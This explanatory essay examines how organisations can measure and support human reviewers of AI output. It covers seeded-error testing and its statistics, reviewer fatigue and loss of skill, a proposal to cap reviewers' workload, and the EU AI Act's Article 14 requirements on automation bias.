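| Seeded errors | Margin if 70% are accepted | Time for the whole team | Time for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
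| 50 | 13 points | 4 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 100 | 9 points | 8 weeks | 42 weeks |
| 200 | 6 points | 17 weeks | 83 weeks |

An organisation can therefore measure its team's performance within a few months, but measuring one reviewer equally well would take more than a year and a half. Ranking individual reviewers after a month would be little better than ranking them at random, unless the differences between them were very large.

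Detecting an improvement takes even more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false-acceptance rate from 70% to 60%, an organisation would need about 350 seeded errors before the change and another 350 after it.

The margin-of-error formula is also unreliable when the measured false-acceptance rate is near 0% or 100%. If a reviewer catches all 50 seeded errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The margin also covers only sampling error. If seeded errors are easier to find than real ones, adding more of them will narrow the margin, but the estimate will still understate how often the reviewer accepts real errors.

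### Reporting errors caught and false alarms

The seeded items must include some sound outputs, so that the organisation can also measure how often reviewers reject good work. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs, and a new procedure lowers their false-acceptance rate from 70% to 50%. If wrongful rejections stay at 5%, d′ rises from 1.12 to 1.64, and reviewers have become better at telling sound outputs from flawed ones. But if wrongful rejections rise to 13%, d′ stays the same, and reviewers have only become stricter.

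In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, those stricter reviewers would catch 10 more errors but also send back about 77 more good outputs. The lower false-acceptance rate alone is therefore not enough to judge whether the new procedure is worth having.

Adding one sound item for each seeded error would give the team of five a total of 24 items a week, or six hours of reviewing. Specialists would also have to prepare and confirm the items, which would probably take much longer.

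### Recognised seeds, tired reviewers and lost skill

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded items, perhaps because a report has an old date or a colleague has mentioned it. They would then catch more seeded errors without reviewing ordinary work any better. An organisation can look for this by comparing results on new seeded items with those on items it has used for months, and by checking whether reviewers spend longer on seeded items than on similar ordinary reports. The organisation also has to intercept every seeded error after the reviewer's verdict, or the hospital might act on one.

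Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. Measures also tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. If pay depends on catching seeded errors, reviewers may look only for the kinds of error the organisation plants. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed seed should instead lead to a break, a change of task or more training. That is a better use of the information, but one miss is weak evidence that someone is tired, because a reviewer who normally misses one seed in five will sometimes miss one when fully alert.

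Other warning signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviewers who spend less time on each item while approving as many as before, disagree with the AI less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. However, reviewers might also speed up because they have become more skilled, or disagree less because the AI has improved. Seeded items can help distinguish these explanations.

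Breaks, shorter shifts and changes of task are reasonable responses to fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which is some evidence that fatigue affects people supervising AI. But the test didn't include breaks, so it can't show how much they would help.

Loss of skill is slower and harder to notice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who approves AI-written contracts for years may forget how to write one, and a new employee may never learn.

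The argument is plausible, but the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is largely about people using AI or other automation, not about how reviewing AI affects reviewing skill. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't show that those people became worse at finding errors, let alone that reviewers do.

Still, the usual remedy takes fairly few resources. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do some of the underlying work regularly without AI, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* similarly argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more cases. Using some practice cases with known answers also shows whether a reviewer is skilled enough for answer-first review. An organisation could test whether extra practice protects reviewers' skill by giving it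 to a random half of them.

### Supporting reviewers or limiting what reaches them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers fail largely because of how companies design AI systems and organise work. Developers tell users to check everything but give them few ways to do it. They should build in questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" and pauses before serious actions. Organisations that use AI should provide breaks and training, drop targets that reward fast approval, and stop people from reviewing work they would benefit from approving.

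The best argument for breaks, separate roles, audits and seeded errors is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing when their own judgement is slipping, which people can't reliably do. Better review conditions could also improve the AI itself where developers train it on users' approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue against expecting users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Search engine users evaluate a page, they say, but users of an agent have to authorise actions while trying to follow a plan with many steps. They also argue against counting on better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, because this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and because training on human preferences itself needs attentive people.

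Nobody has tested Mitchell and colleagues' proposed measures together, and some have had disappointing results on their own. In *AI Watchdog*, for example, making people write a response to a warning had no detectable benefit. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

Naito thinks supporting reviewers can't be enough where anyone may submit work, as in patent offices, courts and scientific journals. AI lets people submit more and longer documents, and the time needed to review them may grow exponentially, while institutions typically hire reviewers at a steadier pace. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. More accurate AI doesn't necessarily help either. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals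 still rise by half.

Recording a first judgement and comparing work with a standard both take time. If these steps lengthen each review from 10 minutes to 15, a team of five that reviews 900 reports a week will be able to review only 600. Unless the organisation also reduces the number of reports, the protocol can make review worse overall, even if it improves each individual review.

Naito's solution is to limit the workload without judging whether any submission is right. Using AI to decide which submissions deserve review would bring back AI errors, and using people would consume the time that the limit is meant to protect. So a computer instead counts features such as pages, claims and references, and calculates a score:

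S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a feature's count divided by the usual count in that field, and each w is that feature's weight. If all the weights are 1, a patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. An ordinary application scores 1 and goes straight into the queue. Reviewers work through the queue for up to a fixed number of hours a week and leave the rest for later.

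People who submit unusually long documents, or too many of them, must give up some of their own time. Naito gives the example of waiting at an office that checks identity, for two hours multiplied by how far the score exceeds the limit. Someone eight times over the limit would wait 16 hours. Naito doesn't recommend this version, because it would be particularly hard on disabled people and those who live far away, and wealthy applicants could pay others to wait.

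In Naito's simulation of 100,000 combinations of assumed values, using both limits on submissions and the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Most combinations showed no advantage if people learned to beat the score within about six years. None of the values came from a working system, so the simulation cannot establish whether the scheme would work. Naito considers the limits on submissions and reviewing hours more robust than the score.

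The two proposals address different problems. Limiting the queue gives reviewers time but doesn't help them recognise an error, and a short legal brief with one invented case would still reach them. Support for reviewers is of little use if they have 30 seconds for each document. Naito accepts that strengthening supervision may be enough where an institution controls its own workload, as with a hospital's medical staff. Most organisations that review their own AI's work are in that position, so they should set a simple limit on hours and put most of their effort into the measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A journal or patent office that receives large numbers of submissions has more reason to limit them first.

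### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act also relies on human reviewers, and it mentions automation bias by name. The amended *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires companies that provide systems the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

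A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. If each person accepts 70% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 49% of them, but if they always make the same mistakes, both will accept 70%. The second person should therefore not see the first one's verdict.

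Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in education and credit scoring. The start date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

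The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the 2027 and 2028 dates. It lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay and notes that only one, on quality management, had been published by then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and argues that the Omnibus mainly provided more time.

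Even when it applies, Article 14 will cover only a small part of AI review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. They add that providers can sometimes decide for themselves that a system isn't high-risk because it only supports a human decision, even though automation bias can affect those decisions.

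Knowing that people trust AI too much isn't enough to solve the problem. The benefit of the general warning that Vicente and Matute tested failed to replicate, and flawed advice misled the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study despite their training. A reviewer who knows about this tendency may still not know which of the day's 40 reports is wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that displaying a notice wouldn't satisfy the rule, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but they worry that providers will treat a notice as enough. Their reading seems the better one, although no court appears to have tested it. But the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, while the employer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload and training. A separate article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence and support, but it doesn't mention automation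 bias. The Omnibus also weakened the Act's general duty on AI training. Employers previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy, and now they only have to support its development.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider might comply by encouraging overseers to doubt everything, which would harm people whose applications the AI had judged correctly. A regulator would need to see both error rates to notice this.

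Automation bias would also be difficult to prove, because one wrong approval could have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine records such as how quickly people decided. Results on seeded items would be much better evidence, especially if a comparison group had judged the same items without the AI's suggestions.

Seeded items can't test oversight of decisions that have no agreed correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier imagine a hiring system that picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's fairness threshold of 80%, but the employer might still consider the process fair. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the AI too much or may agree with the employer, and adding more seeded items wouldn't show which.
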